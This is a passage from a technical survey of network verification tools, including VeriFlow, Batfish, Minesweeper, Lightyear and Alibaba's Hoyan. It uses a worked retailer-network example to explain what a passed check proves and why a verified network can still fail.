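Their method sorts packets into equivalence classes. Two packets are in the same class if every device in the network treats them identically. Before the controller's change, all packets to the retailer's servers formed one class. The new rule split it in two, with destinations up to 10.0.1.127 in one class and the rest in the other. A checker then needs to follow only one packet from each class, such as one to 10.0.1.5 and one to 10.0.1.130. The engineer's test missed the fault because it covered only one of the two classes.

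Grouping packets into classes makes fast checks possible because many packets share the same behaviour and a typical change affects a small part of the network (Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, *Delta-net*, 2017).

VeriFlow works in software-defined networks, where a central controller writes the forwarding tables directly. It sits between the controller and the routers and intercepts every rule. In the retailer's network, it would handle the new rule like this:

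1. It looks up the existing rules that overlap with 10.0.1.128/25 and works out which classes the new rule changes. Here there is one, the packets to 10.0.1.128 and above.
2. It draws a graph of where each router would send that class: A to C, and C to D.
3. It searches the graph for a path that reaches D without F, and finds one.
4. It drops the rule before A receives it, or installs it and alerts the operator, depending on what the operator has chosen for this invariant.

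As Khurshid and colleagues note, the operator doesn't have to inspect or trust the controller's code. But the controller does have to send its rules in a safe order, because VeriFlow checks each rule against the state of the network when the rule arrives. To add a second firewall behind C, for example, the controller would have to route C's traffic through that firewall first.

Khurshid and colleagues tested VeriFlow on a simulated network of 172 routers, using 90,000 real internet routing updates. Checks took 0.38 milliseconds on average, and 97.8% finished within one millisecond. Most were this fast because 94.5% of the updates affected only one class of packets. The slowest check took 159 milliseconds, for an update that affected 511 classes.

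VeriFlow handles large disruptions least well. When the researchers removed links from the network one at a time, two-thirds of the removals changed more than 1,000 classes, and the average check took 1.15 seconds. No checker can block a link failure, but a controller can also write a rule that changes thousands of classes. In such cases VeriFlow may have to install rules before checking them, so it could not block the changes that affect the most traffic. Khurshid and colleagues suggest raising an immediate alarm when a large number of classes is affected. An operator of an autonomous network could also make the controller wait whenever the number passes a limit.

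Header space analysis also became faster in 2013. *Real time Network Policy Checking Using Header Space Analysis*, by Kazemian and others, presented a version that likewise checks each proposed change in a software-defined network.

### Current scale

In 2020, *APKeep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) reported that existing methods could already check a rule in less than a millisecond. It was harder to handle thousands of rule changes at once after a failure or a new intent. *Flash* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) called such a burst an update storm and reported that existing techniques couldn't keep up.

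In *EPVerifier*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2024) traced much of the delay to the equivalence classes. Each class is defined across the whole network, so when the retailer's new rule splits the class of server packets, a class-based checker has to relabel every link that carries that class, including B–F and F–D, where nothing has changed. In a simulated network of 87 routers, this bookkeeping took more than three-quarters of the checking time in large storms.

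EPVerifier instead stores, for each direction of each link, the set of packets that the link carries. The retailer's rule changes only two of these sets, moving the packets to 10.0.1.128/25 from A–B's to A–C's. Following packets through the network takes longer, because the program has to intersect the sets along each path, but in a large storm the faster updates save more time than this adds. The program can also give each processor core its own group of routers.

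According to Zhao and colleagues, EPVerifier checks a burst of a million updates in about 10 seconds on average, or roughly 10 microseconds per update. Their largest test used a synthetic network with 315 nodes and 40,770 links. On an 8-core computer, EPVerifier took 26 seconds to add a million rules, delete them and check for loops, while Flash took 801. On two small networks, EPVerifier had no clear advantage over Flash.

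The 315-node data set contains 249 million rules, but the test as described loads only the million the researchers had selected, so the 26 seconds is not the time for checking all 249 million. A test on a commercial data-centre backbone with hundreds of switches gives stronger evidence of practical use. The researchers checked 50 update storms there, and EPVerifier was again much faster than Flash.

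*NDD* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved the way checkers store sets of packets. Many checkers use binary decision diagrams, which represent a set as a chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit. The set 1xxxxxxx needs only one question, about its first bit. But when rules involve several fields, the chart repeats the same questions about one field for different values of another. Large networks can produce on the order of 100 million redundant questions.

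A network decision diagram (NDD) tests one whole field at a time, such as the destination address, and uses a small binary diagram to represent the values of that field. In Li and colleagues' example of a network with four devices, this cuts the number of binary tests from 50 to 24. They rebuilt five existing checkers, including APKeep, with NDDs and found that this cut both time and memory by a factor of about 100. The gain depends on most rules using few fields, which is common. In Purdue University's campus network, for example, only 25 of 392 access control lists (lists of filter rules) matched on more than one field. Li and colleagues caution that NDDs might be no better than the older diagrams if most rules used most of the fields.

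These figures come from different computers and different tests, so they don't form a single trend. Still, the time a check takes is no longer a good reason to let a controller write ordinary forwarding rules without one.

### The content of a pass

Suppose the retailer removes the faulty rule and the check now passes. This means that if the devices forward packets as the model describes and their tables match the snapshot, no packet from 192.168.0.0/16, whatever its other header bits, reaches 10.0.1.0/24 without crossing F.

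The check covers only the property the retailer wrote down. A network that dropped every packet would pass too, so the retailer also needs to check that the tills can reach the servers. Passing doesn't show that F blocks guests either, since the invariant only requires their packets to go through F. The model also omits delay and router memory. Because it omits memory, the tables at Rogers could have passed every check of where packets go shortly before the core routers crashed.

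A proof that no packet can reach a destination covers only the bits in the model. Header space analysis leaves out a packet's contents because it assumes that devices ignore them. Modeling a device that reads the contents, such as an intrusion detection system, would require a string of bits that covers the whole packet.

The model of each device also matters. VeriFlow's prototype can't handle rules that rewrite headers, and Zhao and colleagues leave the full design for such rules to future work, so a retailer that translates addresses would need a different checker. Sometimes a rough model is enough. If engineers don't know how a device rewrites the source port, Kazemian and colleagues let the model output every possible port. The check stays sound because the real port is always included, but it may raise a false alarm about a port the device never uses.

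Of the conditions a proof depends on, the snapshot of the network's tables goes out of date soonest. A program that reads the tables every ten minutes can miss a fault that lasts five minutes. Zhao and colleagues warn that a result may be invalid if the network changes between the snapshot and the arrival of the new rules. VeriFlow reduces this problem by intercepting each rule, but it can do so only where the controller writes the tables. In many networks, the controller instead changes a setting such as a link cost, and the routers compute new tables themselves. They also do this when a link breaks. The new tables don't exist until the change is live, so a check beforehand has to predict them from the configuration.

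## Proving that a configuration holds through failures and changes

Routers recompute their tables after every link failure, change in link weight or new route from a neighbouring network, so a proof about the current tables may be out of date within minutes. To get a proof that lasts longer, an operator has to check the configuration, covering all the tables it can produce.

In the retailer's network, engineers have removed the controller's faulty row. Router A again sends all packets for the payment servers through B and the firewall F, so the invariant holds. Then a digger cuts the cable between A and B. A switches to its backup route through C, which has no firewall, and guests can reach the servers unchecked. Nobody has changed the configuration. It contained this fault from the start, but the fault had no effect until the cable was cut.

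### Counting the cases

A network with 200 links has one state in which every link works, 200 states with one link down, and 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 states with two links down. That makes 20,101 states with at most two links down. Allowing a third failure brings the total to about 1.3 million.

Other networks add more cases to check. Networks use a protocol called BGP to announce which addresses they can reach, and a neighbour can announce almost any route at any time. An environment is one combination of working links and neighbours' announcements. A checker can compute the tables for one environment at a time or analyse many together.

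### Batfish computes the tables

In 2015, Fogel, Fung and colleagues, in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, presented Batfish, a program that predicts the tables from the configuration files. It works in four stages:

1. Batfish turns the files into logical facts, such as "A's link to B has cost 1", and adds general rules for how each routing protocol works.
2. The user supplies an environment. Batfish applies the rules to the facts repeatedly, deriving new facts about routes, until a round adds nothing new. The tables follow from the final facts.
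3. A solver searches the tables for a packet that violates the property.
4. Batfish traces that packet through the network and shows which routes and filter lines decided its path.

In the retailer's network, suppose the links A–B, B–F and F–D each have a cost of 1, and A–C and C–D each have a cost of 5. In the first round of stage 2, F and C learn routes to the servers from D, at costs of 1 and 5. In the second, B learns a route through F at cost 2, and A learns one through C at cost 10. In the third, A learns a route through B at cost 3 and prefers it. The fourth round changes nothing, so Batfish stops, and the invariant holds. If the user marks A–B as down, A never learns the route through B and keeps the one through C, and in stage 3 Batfish finds a guest packet that avoids F.

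Batfish finds this fault only if someone asks about that failure. Fogel and colleagues tested the failure of each interface (a router's connection to a link), one at a time, in two university networks, 199 in one and 279 in the other. They looked for packets that normally arrive but would not after the failure. They reported 93 violations, and the operators confirmed 21 as undesired. Many of the others were deliberate, often because a backup link would have cost too much, and some came from a wrong assumption in Batfish's model.

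One example, based on a real university network, shows why such faults stay hidden. Two routers connect a customer to the network, and the second router's list of acceptable routes lacks one of the customer's address ranges. The customer notices nothing, because the first router carries all the traffic for that range. When the first router fails, the range becomes unreachable.

Computing the tables of the larger network for one environment took 238 minutes, so computing them for all 199 failures one after another would have taken about 33 days. Fogel and colleagues suggest running the cases in parallel. They advise operators with little hardware to check the failure-free case before a change and the failures afterwards. This works poorly for an autonomous network, because the change would already be live when the check found a fault.

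Brown, Fogel and Halperin (2023) report that Batfish has since become three orders of magnitude faster and can analyze networks with thousands of devices within minutes. But even at one minute per scenario, 20,101 scenarios would take one machine two weeks.

### Minesweeper searches for a violation

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents Minesweeper, a program that checks a configuration without going through the environments one by one. Minesweeper generates a formula N whose solutions are the network's stable states, in which no router would switch to another route given what its neighbours offer. To check a property P, it passes N ∧ ¬P to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that none exist. Any solution is a stable state that violates P.

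A simplified encoding of the retailer's network needs one variable per link. Let f_AB be 1 if the link between A and B has failed and 0 if it works, and define the other four variables in the same way. The constraints are:

- fromB = (f_AB = 0) ∧ (f_BF = 0) ∧ (f_FD = 0), meaning that A receives a route from B
- fromC = (f_AC = 0) ∧ (f_CD = 0), meaning that A receives a route from C
- toB = fromB, because A always takes the cheaper route through B if it exists
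- toC = fromC ∧ ¬fromB, because A uses C only as a backup

A guest packet can avoid F only if A sends it to C, so the property P is ¬toC and its negation is toC. A last constraint limits the number of failures to k:

f_AB + f_BF + f_FD + f_AC + f_CD ≤ k

With k = 0, every link works, so fromB is true and toC is false. The solver reports that no solution exists, so the invariant holds. With k = 1, the solver can set f_AB to 1, which makes fromB false and toC true. This is the fault that the digger exposed. Setting f_BF or f_FD to 1 also gives a solution, so three of the five possible single failures break the invariant.

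Engineers can repair this with a filter on C that drops guest packets to the payment servers. Minesweeper handles filters with separate variables for where a router would send a packet and where the packet actually goes. With the filter in place, no guest packet gets from C to D whatever A chooses, and the solver finds no violation for any k.

The real encoding also includes the packet's addresses and ports and the contents of every route message. Minesweeper doesn't fix the contents of messages from other networks, so the solver can try any announcement a neighbour might make. This matters because announcements affect each other. In one of Beckett and colleagues' examples, three neighbours offer routes to the same destination. The property holds if an analysis considers only the first route. It appears to fail when the second is added, because a router prefers the second route to the first.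 It holds again when the third is added, because another router prefers the third route to the second and never passes the second on.

Minesweeper found 120 violations in 152 networks of a large cloud provider, each with 2 to 25 routers. The networks had been in use for years, so the easy bugs were probably already gone. In 67 cases, an outside network could announce a route to the address that staff use to log in to a router, and so divert their traffic. Another 29 violations were differences between the filters of routers with the same role, possibly caused by copying mistakes. The remaining 24 involved routers dropping packets deep inside the network, and most of these were not serious. Every check on these networks finished within 1.5 seconds. Checks on artificial data-centre networks with hundreds of routers took up to five minutes.

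The number of possible failures still matters when a tool uses a solver. According to *Tiramisu* (2019), solver-based tools perform very poorly when they have to explore failures. A possible explanation, from *Plankton* (2019), is that routers mostly compute least-cost paths, which an ordinary program can do much faster than a general-purpose solver. Whether many easy computations are faster than one hard search depends on the network.

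The solver does have an advantage when a configuration has several stable states. If two routers each prefer to send traffic through the other, either one can end up as the exit, depending on whose message arrives first. A simulation reaches only one of these outcomes, while Minesweeper covers both. But if routing never settles, N has no solutions, and the check passes whatever property is being tested.

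### Splitting the proof into local contracts

Checking all routers together becomes impractical as networks grow, so several tools split the proof. *Kirigami, the Verifiable Art of Network Cutting* (2022) describes cutting a network into fragments, each with an assumption about the routes that arrive from outside and a guarantee about the routes it sends. If every fragment meets its guarantee whenever its neighbours meet theirs, the property being checked holds for the whole network.

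Lightyear, which Alan Tang, Ryan Beckett and colleagues presented in 2023, takes this down to single routers and connections. A common rule it can check is that a company must not pass routes learned from one internet provider on to another. Three local contracts are enough:

1. The router facing the first provider puts a tag on every route it learns there.
2. Every router inside the company keeps the tag.
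3. The router facing the second provider refuses to announce tagged routes.

Checking each contract requires reading only one router's configuration. A route from the first provider can reach the second only through a chain of these routers, so if every contract holds, it never gets there. The proof also holds for any number of link failures, because a failed link stops messages but can't remove the tag from those that still arrive. Operators therefore don't need to list 20,101 scenarios, or even choose a k. Tang and colleagues used the method to verify three properties of a cloud provider's network with hundreds of routers and tens of thousands of connections.

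This works well for rules about what must never happen. It can't show that tills will reach the payment servers no matter how many failures occur, because enough failures would disconnect them.

Microsoft's RCDC, which Karthick Jayaraman, Nikolaj Bjørner and colleagues described in *Validating Datacenters at Scale* (2019), derives its contracts from the regular design of a data centre. The design determines which next hops a switch should have for each address range, so RCDC can compare each switch's actual table with its contract separately, without a snapshot of the whole network. RCDC checks only current tables, but the contracts include spare next hops, so it can detect a missing backup before anyone needs it. Less regular networks are harder to split into separate checks. Engineers at Alibaba Cloud considered a modular method for BGP but found it hard to apply to their network, partly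 because they would have had to specify local constraints.

A model can also cover more cases by containing less detail. *ACORN* (2022) lets routers in the model choose among more routes than real routers would. As with other rough models, a pass is still sound, but there can be false alarms. If the retailer's model lets A choose B or C regardless of cost, the check fails until engineers put the filter on C. After that it passes, and the result holds for every possible link cost. This kind of proof is particularly useful for an autonomous network, because the controller can change costs without a new check of this rule.

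### Using more computers

*S2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Batfish's method but divides the work among several servers. Each server simulates some of the switches, and the simulated switches exchange route messages across servers. Memory is the main bottleneck, so S2 also processes the address ranges in batches and writes each batch's routes to disk before starting the next. If one range affects another, S2 has to keep both in the same batch. For example, a switch may announce a summary route only if it has one of the specific routes that the summary covers.

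In a test on a real data centre with more than 16,000 switches and about 200 million routes, S2 finished in 16 minutes, while Batfish ran out of memory. Batfish could also finish when it used the same batching as S2 to reduce memory use, but it came close to the memory limit. On artificial networks, S2 handled more than 10,000 switches and a billion routes within two hours.

Each S2 run still covers only one environment. At 16 minutes a run, checking the 20,101 failure scenarios of a 200-link network would take 223 days, and a data centre of this size has far more links and therefore more scenarios. S2 can check very large networks, but local contracts are more promising for checking them under many failure scenarios.

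### Hoyan at Alibaba

The best public evidence from daily operation comes from Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider whose global network connects tens of data centres. Alibaba Cloud has used a verifier called Hoyan since 2018, and *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version. The network has more than 2,000 routers and on the order of a million address ranges and a billion traffic flows.

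Before a change, Hoyan applies the planned commands to a model of the network and simulates the resulting routes. It then simulates the traffic on those routes and compares the outcome with what the operators said they wanted. To save time, it simulates only one route or flow from each equivalence class. On ten servers, simulating the routes takes 6.6 minutes and simulating the traffic takes another 3.6.

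Alibaba's engineers submit tens of high-risk changes a week to Hoyan for checking. The company's automation submits hundreds of low-risk ones, which it carries out without human involvement, so software at Alibaba already has to pass a check before it changes a live network.

Hoyan catches tens of risky changes a year. According to the published figures for 2024, wrong commands caused 37.5% of them, flaws in the plan 34.4%, and faults already present in the network 15.6%. These percentages are consistent with a total of 32 cases. Faults already present in the network are the hardest for a human reviewer to find.

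Operators wanted to move traffic for one address range from Alibaba's old network to its new one. Two routers, M1 and M2, had a rule that refused all routes from the new network. The operators planned to delete this rule so that a second one below it, prepared in advance, would accept the one route they needed. The second rule was missing on M1, but this had no effect while the first rule refused everything. Hoyan showed that after the change M1 would still refuse the route, and that its traffic would detour through M2 and overload a link. Reading the planned commands would not have revealed the problem, because the commands were correct.

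According to Yuan and colleagues, misconfiguration once caused 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%. That share could also have fallen because other incidents became more common. If the number of other incidents had stayed the same, those from misconfiguration would have dropped by about 96%. The figures come from Hoyan's own developers, and there is no similar network without Hoyan for comparison. Still, a fall this large is hard to explain if Hoyan's checks did little, and the cases the developers describe are specific.

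Hoyan can also check whether a property still holds when up to k routers or links fail, and these checks have found about five faults in the live network. When any check fails, people still have to find the line of configuration responsible. For complicated violations, this sometimes delays a change by days. An autonomous system would at least stop the change after a failed check, but it might not be able to work out what to do instead.

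### What the operator can conclude from a pass

If the retailer's repaired configuration passes with k = 1 and the model matches the equipment, the operator knows that no guest packet reaches a payment server without crossing F, as long as at most one link has failed and the routers have settled on their routes. The operator doesn't need to run the check again when one link breaks. The proof doesn't cover a second broken link, and it covers a new link cost only if it was done for all costs.

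The operator also has to specify what should stay the same. In another case at Alibaba, an operator planned to move traffic for certain IPv6 addresses to a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that this traffic would move but also predicted an overloaded link. The operator had typed a command meant for IPv4 addresses, and the router would have applied the new preference to all IPv6 routes. When the operator added a requirement that other routes not change, Hoyan identified the routes that would move by mistake.

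Most verifiers lack the check that produced the warning about the overloaded link. *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* (Li, Ye et al., 2024) lists Batfish, Minesweeper and the original Hoyan among the tools for qualitative properties such as reachability. S2 supports five kinds of query, none of them about load or delay. Alibaba added traffic simulation from 2020, after Hoyan stopped most reachability incidents and overload became one of the main remaining problems.

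A load check is also weaker evidence than a reachability check. A proof about guest packets covers every packet a guest could send, but Hoyan's load result applies only to the traffic that Alibaba's monitoring system recorded. The same routes could be congested on the day of a big sale. Delay is even harder to verify because it depends on how packets queue in each router from moment to moment. The retailer's controller is meant to keep delay under 50 milliseconds, but none of these tools can prove that a new route will do so.

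### The network in the middle of a change

All these methods check the network before or after a change, when routing has settled. Beckett and colleagues state that Minesweeper can't verify the states in between, and Alibaba plans to verify changes in progress but doesn't do so yet. A mixture of the old and new configurations can be unsafe even when each is safe on its own.

In the retailer's original network of four routers, without the firewall, let A send guests' packets to B and the tills' packets to C. Since only guests use B, it drops everything addressed to a payment server. C lets everything through. Then C becomes congested, and the controller decides to swap the two: guests will use C, tills will use B, and the drop rule will move from B to C. Both configurations keep guests out and let the tills in. But the three routers don't change at the same instant, and every order causes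 trouble:

| Router that changes first | Effect until the others follow |
|---|---|
| A | Guests go to C, which still lets them reach the servers |
| B | Guests still go to B, which now lets them reach the servers |
| C | Tills still go to C, which now drops their packets |

Mark Reitblatt, Nate Foster and colleagues addressed this in *Abstractions for Network Update* (2012). They defined per-packet consistency, which means that the old configuration or the new one handles each packet along its whole path, and never a mixture. They achieved it with a two-phase update, in which every packet carries a version number. In the retailer's network, it would go like this:

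1. A already marks all incoming packets as version 1, and all existing rows apply only to version 1. The controller adds the version 2 rows to B and C. No packet uses them yet.
2. The controller switches A to the new rows. A now marks incoming packets as version 2 and sends guests to C and tills to B. Packets already on their way still carry version 1, so the old rows handle them.
3. When the last version 1 packets have left the network, the controller deletes the old rows.

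Reitblatt and colleagues proved that if the old and new configurations both satisfy a property of single packets' paths, the network satisfies it throughout such an update. An operator needs to verify only those two configurations, not the mixtures of them. But routers have to store both sets of rows for a while, which can double the space they need. The guarantee also doesn't cover congestion, since traffic following the old configuration may briefly share a link with traffic following the new one.

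Two-phase updates work where a controller writes the forwarding tables. If it changes a link cost instead, the routers recompute their own tables at slightly different times, and no version number separates the old routes from the new ones. The retailer can still protect the payment servers by putting the same guest filter on B and C and keeping both there during the change. Guest packets then reach a filter on either path, even while some routers use the old routes and others use the new ones.

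## How a proved network can still fail

With the same guest filter on B and C, the retailer can prove that no guest packet reaches a payment server, whichever route the controller prefers. The check can pass and the servers can still be exposed, for any of four reasons:

- The specification leaves something out. The retailer wrote a rule about guests and forgot the cleaning company's tablets, which use other addresses.
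- The model differs from the equipment. C's software treats a line of the filter differently from the checker's model of C.
- The checker has a bug and passes a configuration that breaks the rule.
- The check doesn't cover the action that does the harm. An engineer logs in to C and deletes the filter by hand.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

At Alibaba, an operator correctly specified what a change should do but forgot to add that all other routes should stay the same. Hoyan, the company's verifier, confirmed the intended effect, but the change also altered other routes, and the operators had to roll it back. In the IPv6 case, Hoyan's warning about an overloaded link had exposed a similar omission in time. Yuan and colleagues now help operators avoid such omissions, for example by adding "others do not change" to a specification by default.

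A tool can supply a few ready-made properties that suit almost any network, such as the absence of forwarding loops. Someone has to translate the others from a contract, a security policy or an engineer's idea of the design into addresses, ports and routers. Of the 12 types of change that Hoyan has to support, 9 need more than a statement about what can reach what. *Putting network verification to good use* argues that the interfaces of verification tools are too low-level for the invariants engineers have in mind. It contrasts them with software testing, where coverage metrics help programmers find gaps in their tests. A similar metric for networks could reveal that no rule concerns router C, but it would not reveal the missing rule about tablets if the rule about guests already covers the same routers.

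Because writing rules is slow, researchers have tried to infer them from the configuration. *Config2Spec*, which Birkner and colleagues presented in 2020, starts with a long list of candidate rules, such as which routers can reach which addresses. It computes the forwarding tables for a sample of link failures and discards every candidate that any of those tables violates. A verifier then checks the remaining candidates against all the failures the user wants to cover. The rules that pass describe what the network does, which may not be what it should do.

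Suppose that two years ago an engineer opened the retailer's filters to let guests reach the server 10.0.1.9, so that a payment app could be tested over the guest Wi-Fi, and then forgot to close them. An inference program would find that guests can always reach 10.0.1.9, even with one link down, and list this as a rule. If the retailer adopts the list as its specification, the checker will reject any change that blocks guests from the server.

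Someone could strike the accidental rules from the list if they knew which ones those were. Netverify's *The Practice of Network Verification in Alibaba Global WAN* describes configurations left by one operator that a successor can't fully understand or doesn't dare to change. Another way to guess what the engineers intended is to compare routers that have the same role, as Minesweeper's developers did. This finds a router that differs from the others, but not a mistake copied to all of them.

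Alibaba's default rule has the same weakness, because it treats the current routes as correct. It is still a good default for a single change, where an unexpected side effect is the main danger. But an operator who wants to know whether the existing network is safe can't take the rules from that network.

### Routers that differ from the model

Every model leaves out some settings. Yuan and colleagues attribute Alibaba's remaining misconfiguration incidents to settings outside Hoyan's scope, such as the maximum packet size. Engineers know about these omissions, but mistakes in how a model represents a command's effect are harder to notice.

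Router manufacturers follow the same protocol standards but fill in the details differently. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) calls these differences vendor-specific behaviours. The last column below gives the share of devices in Alibaba's network that each behaviour could affect.

| Situation | Some vendors' routers | Other vendors' routers | Devices affected |
|---|---|---|---|
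| A packet matches no line of a filter | Forward it | Drop it | 87.5% |
| A router passes on a route that carries a tag | Keep the tag by default | Remove the tag by default | 63.9% |
| An engineer orders the removal of private network numbers from a route's path | Remove all of them | Stop at the first number that isn't private | 7.4% |

Suppose the filter on C lists the packets that C should let through and relies on C to drop everything else. If the retailer replaces C with another vendor's router and copies the filter correctly, guests may still get through, because the new router may allow unlisted packets by default. A checker that models the old vendor's default will approve the new router anyway.

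A proof built from local contracts, such as the proof that one provider's routes never reach another, can be wrong about the real network if the checker models a router incorrectly. If one router in the middle removes tags by default but the checker's model keeps them, the proof succeeds while the real network leaks the routes.

These differences are also hard to trace. In a case from Alibaba, router R2 removed the tags from the routes it sent to R3. R4, which accepted only tagged routes, then rejected a route that it accepted in the model. R2's table matched the model, so an engineer who compared only the tables would have suspected R3 or R4. For a selection of address ranges, Ye and colleagues therefore compare both the messages between routers and all the attributes that affect route choice.

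Hoyan's developers compared its results with the real network and found an accuracy below 60% for 79% of address ranges. They report an accuracy near 100% after correcting for on the order of ten vendor-specific behaviours. The corrections they list were small, between 13 and 66 lines of code each.

Their method finds only differences that occur in the live network, so the first use of a new command remains a risk. The newer version of Hoyan uncovered 16 more vendor-specific behaviours. In one, a vendor's routers treated the cost of a route as zero if the route used a certain kind of tunnel. Hoyan had predicted that a router would split its traffic between two routes of equal cost, but the router sent all of it down one.

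By then, bad monitoring data caused more of Hoyan's errors than vendor-specific behaviours did. Yuan and colleagues list the causes of its errors over six months in 2022 and 2023, and their percentages fit a total of 52 problems. Of these, 28 were in the monitoring data (missing routes, a wrong map of the links or wrong traffic volumes) and only 3 were vendor-specific behaviours. An operator who already has a good model of the routers may gain more by checking the data that goes into it than by refining the model further.

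### Running the real router software

Engineers can run the routers' own software instead of modelling the routers, an approach called emulation. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a Microsoft system that does this for large production networks. The system loads the vendors' software and the production configurations into virtual machines and containers, connects them like the real network and lets them compute their tables.

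An emulated router has the same default settings as the real one and mostly the same bugs, while a model based on the protocol standards has none of those bugs. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017), human error caused 6% of outages, and router bugs caused about six times as many.

Emulation has limited coverage because an emulated network is in only one state at a time, with one set of working links and one set of announcements from its neighbours. To cover the 20,101 failure cases of a 200-link network, engineers would have to create each one and wait for the routers to settle. Even then, the emulated routers might settle on different routes from the real ones if messages arrived in a different order.

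Emulation also used to be expensive and hard to arrange. Ye and colleagues cited a cost of $100 an hour for one data centre, and they couldn't get suitable software from all of Alibaba's vendors. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* that by 2025 all the major vendors offered virtual versions of their routers. Their team at Google lets an emulated network compute its tables, then uses Batfish's existing checks to follow every possible packet through them.

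This combination recovers part of the coverage. For the retailer, it would show that, while all links work, the tables the real software produces let no guest packet through. It would not show what happens after the cable between A and B breaks unless someone emulates that failure too. The virtual routers only simulate the chips that forward packets, so the check would also miss a fault in the real chips.

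Krentsel and colleagues describe a partial outage in Google's network that a model of one correct router could not have predicted. One vendor's router sent an unusual but valid announcement, and another vendor's routing software crashed while reading it. Emulating both routers could have revealed the problem, but only if the emulated network had produced the same announcement. An operator can use a model to search many failures and use emulation to test the model on the most important ones.

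### Bugs in the checker

Verifiers are large programs, and their developers make mistakes too. Birkner, Brodmann and colleagues (2021), in *Metha*, tested three network analysis tools against real router software from Cisco and Juniper. Their program, Metha, works like this:

1. The user supplies a small network and a list of configuration features to test.
2. Metha limits each numerical setting to its minimum, its maximum and one value in between. It then generates configurations in which every pair of features and values appears together at least once.
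3. It gives each configuration to the tool and to a virtual network running the real router software, and compares the resulting routing tables.
4. If the tables differ, Metha repeats the test with different subsets of the statements until it finds the ones responsible.

In one experiment on Batfish, with four routers and 1,794 tests, Metha found 20 bugs. The same number of random configurations exposed only 3. Across all experiments, Metha found 62 bugs: 29 in Batfish, 30 in the tool NV and 3 in the simulator C-BGP. The developers of Batfish and NV confirmed all 59 bugs in their tools.

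Only 10 of the 62 made a tool crash. With the other 52, the tool finished normally but produced a wrong routing table. In one of Birkner and colleagues' examples, a network has to isolate a zone of critical equipment from all other zones. Engineers have forgotten the filter in one zone, but its border router still has an old command for summarising routes. Batfish calculated that this command would make the router discard traffic to the critical zone, and reported that zone as isolated. A real router discards the traffic only under a condition that this network doesn't meet, so packets get through.

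The total of 62 may be slightly too high, because Metha can't detect whether two bugs have the same cause in the tested tool's code. The total also doesn't give the probability that a particular check is wrong, which depends on the commands a network uses. But each bug needed only one or two configuration statements to trigger it, and some of those were common, so an operator can't assume that only unusual networks are affected.

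More recent evidence supports this. Krentsel and colleagues count over 800 issues filed in seven years about Batfish's network model and configuration parsing. This count doesn't measure quality, because a more active user community files more reports. Google's own test in 2025 provides clearer evidence. Batfish couldn't parse any of 1,500 production configurations because they used unsupported features. It was useless for those routers but not dangerous, since the operator could see that there was no result.

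### Bugs around three verified systems

A network controller may run on several servers, so that it survives the crash of one, and the servers then have to agree on the state of the network. Programmers have written formally verified software for this kind of task. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading their code and testing them. They found 16 bugs:

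| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, a tool could pass incorrect programs |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification didn't rule out carrying out a request twice |

Chapar had a typical bug, in which a valid proof relied on a false assumption. The algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. When the network duplicated an old update, the server applied it a second time and could overwrite newer data.

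Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, whereas many of the known bugs they analysed in mature, unverified systems were in the protocols. This is good evidence that the proofs worked where they applied. The faulty specifications, connecting code and tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so developers know where to concentrate their tests. The researchers' test kit for those parts detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

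Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the study excluded faults in operating systems and hardware. For a network controller, the connecting code would include the part that sends commands to routers. If that part drops one command in ten, a proof about the controller's decisions won't prevent the damage.

### The Facebook outage

On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance took down every connection in Facebook's backbone, the network between its data centres. According to Facebook (2021), the command was meant to assess the backbone's capacity. The company had a tool that audits such commands and should have stopped this one, but a bug in the tool let it through.

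Facebook declined to add anything when Communications of the ACM asked for details, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool wrongly assessed the command as safe or detected the danger and failed to block it. A better model would help with the first fault but not the second, which would lie in the connection between the check and the action.

A second failure followed automatically. Facebook's smaller facilities contain DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into addresses. These servers announce their own addresses to the internet over BGP. If a facility's servers lose contact with the data centres, they withdraw the announcements, because the loss usually means the facility's connection is faulty. When the backbone went down, the servers at every facility lost contact and withdrew their announcements, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running.

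The rule makes sense for one facility, since users can go to another, but it does harm when every facility follows it at once. Auditing commands could not have prevented the withdrawal directly, because no further command triggered it. A proof that covered up to two broken links would not have applied either, because every link was down. An autonomous network contains many automatic reactions of this kind, and an operator who checks only the controller's proposals will miss them.

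The withdrawal also slowed the repair, because many of the engineers' internal tools depended on DNS. The outage lasted seven hours, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. Facebook regularly rehearsed losing a data centre or a whole region, but had never simulated losing the backbone.

At Rogers, the missing check was easier to identify: it was the laboratory test that the Low rating had waived.

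### Proofs and physical machines

Philosophers and computer scientists raised a more general objection long before these tools existed. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, look for errors and use the result in their own work, not just because a proof exists. They added that nobody does this for proofs about programs, because those are long and dull.

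Computers now check such proofs, so people don't need to read every step, but they still have to trust the checker and the specification. A widely used checker goes through the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues described. Batfish users, for example, found mistakes in it and filed hundreds of issues. A specification that one operator writes for a single change gets much less scrutiny.

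James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a real machine runs it. By his argument, a proof can establish facts about abstract objects, such as an algorithm or a model of a network, but only observation can show how a physical machine such as a router behaves.

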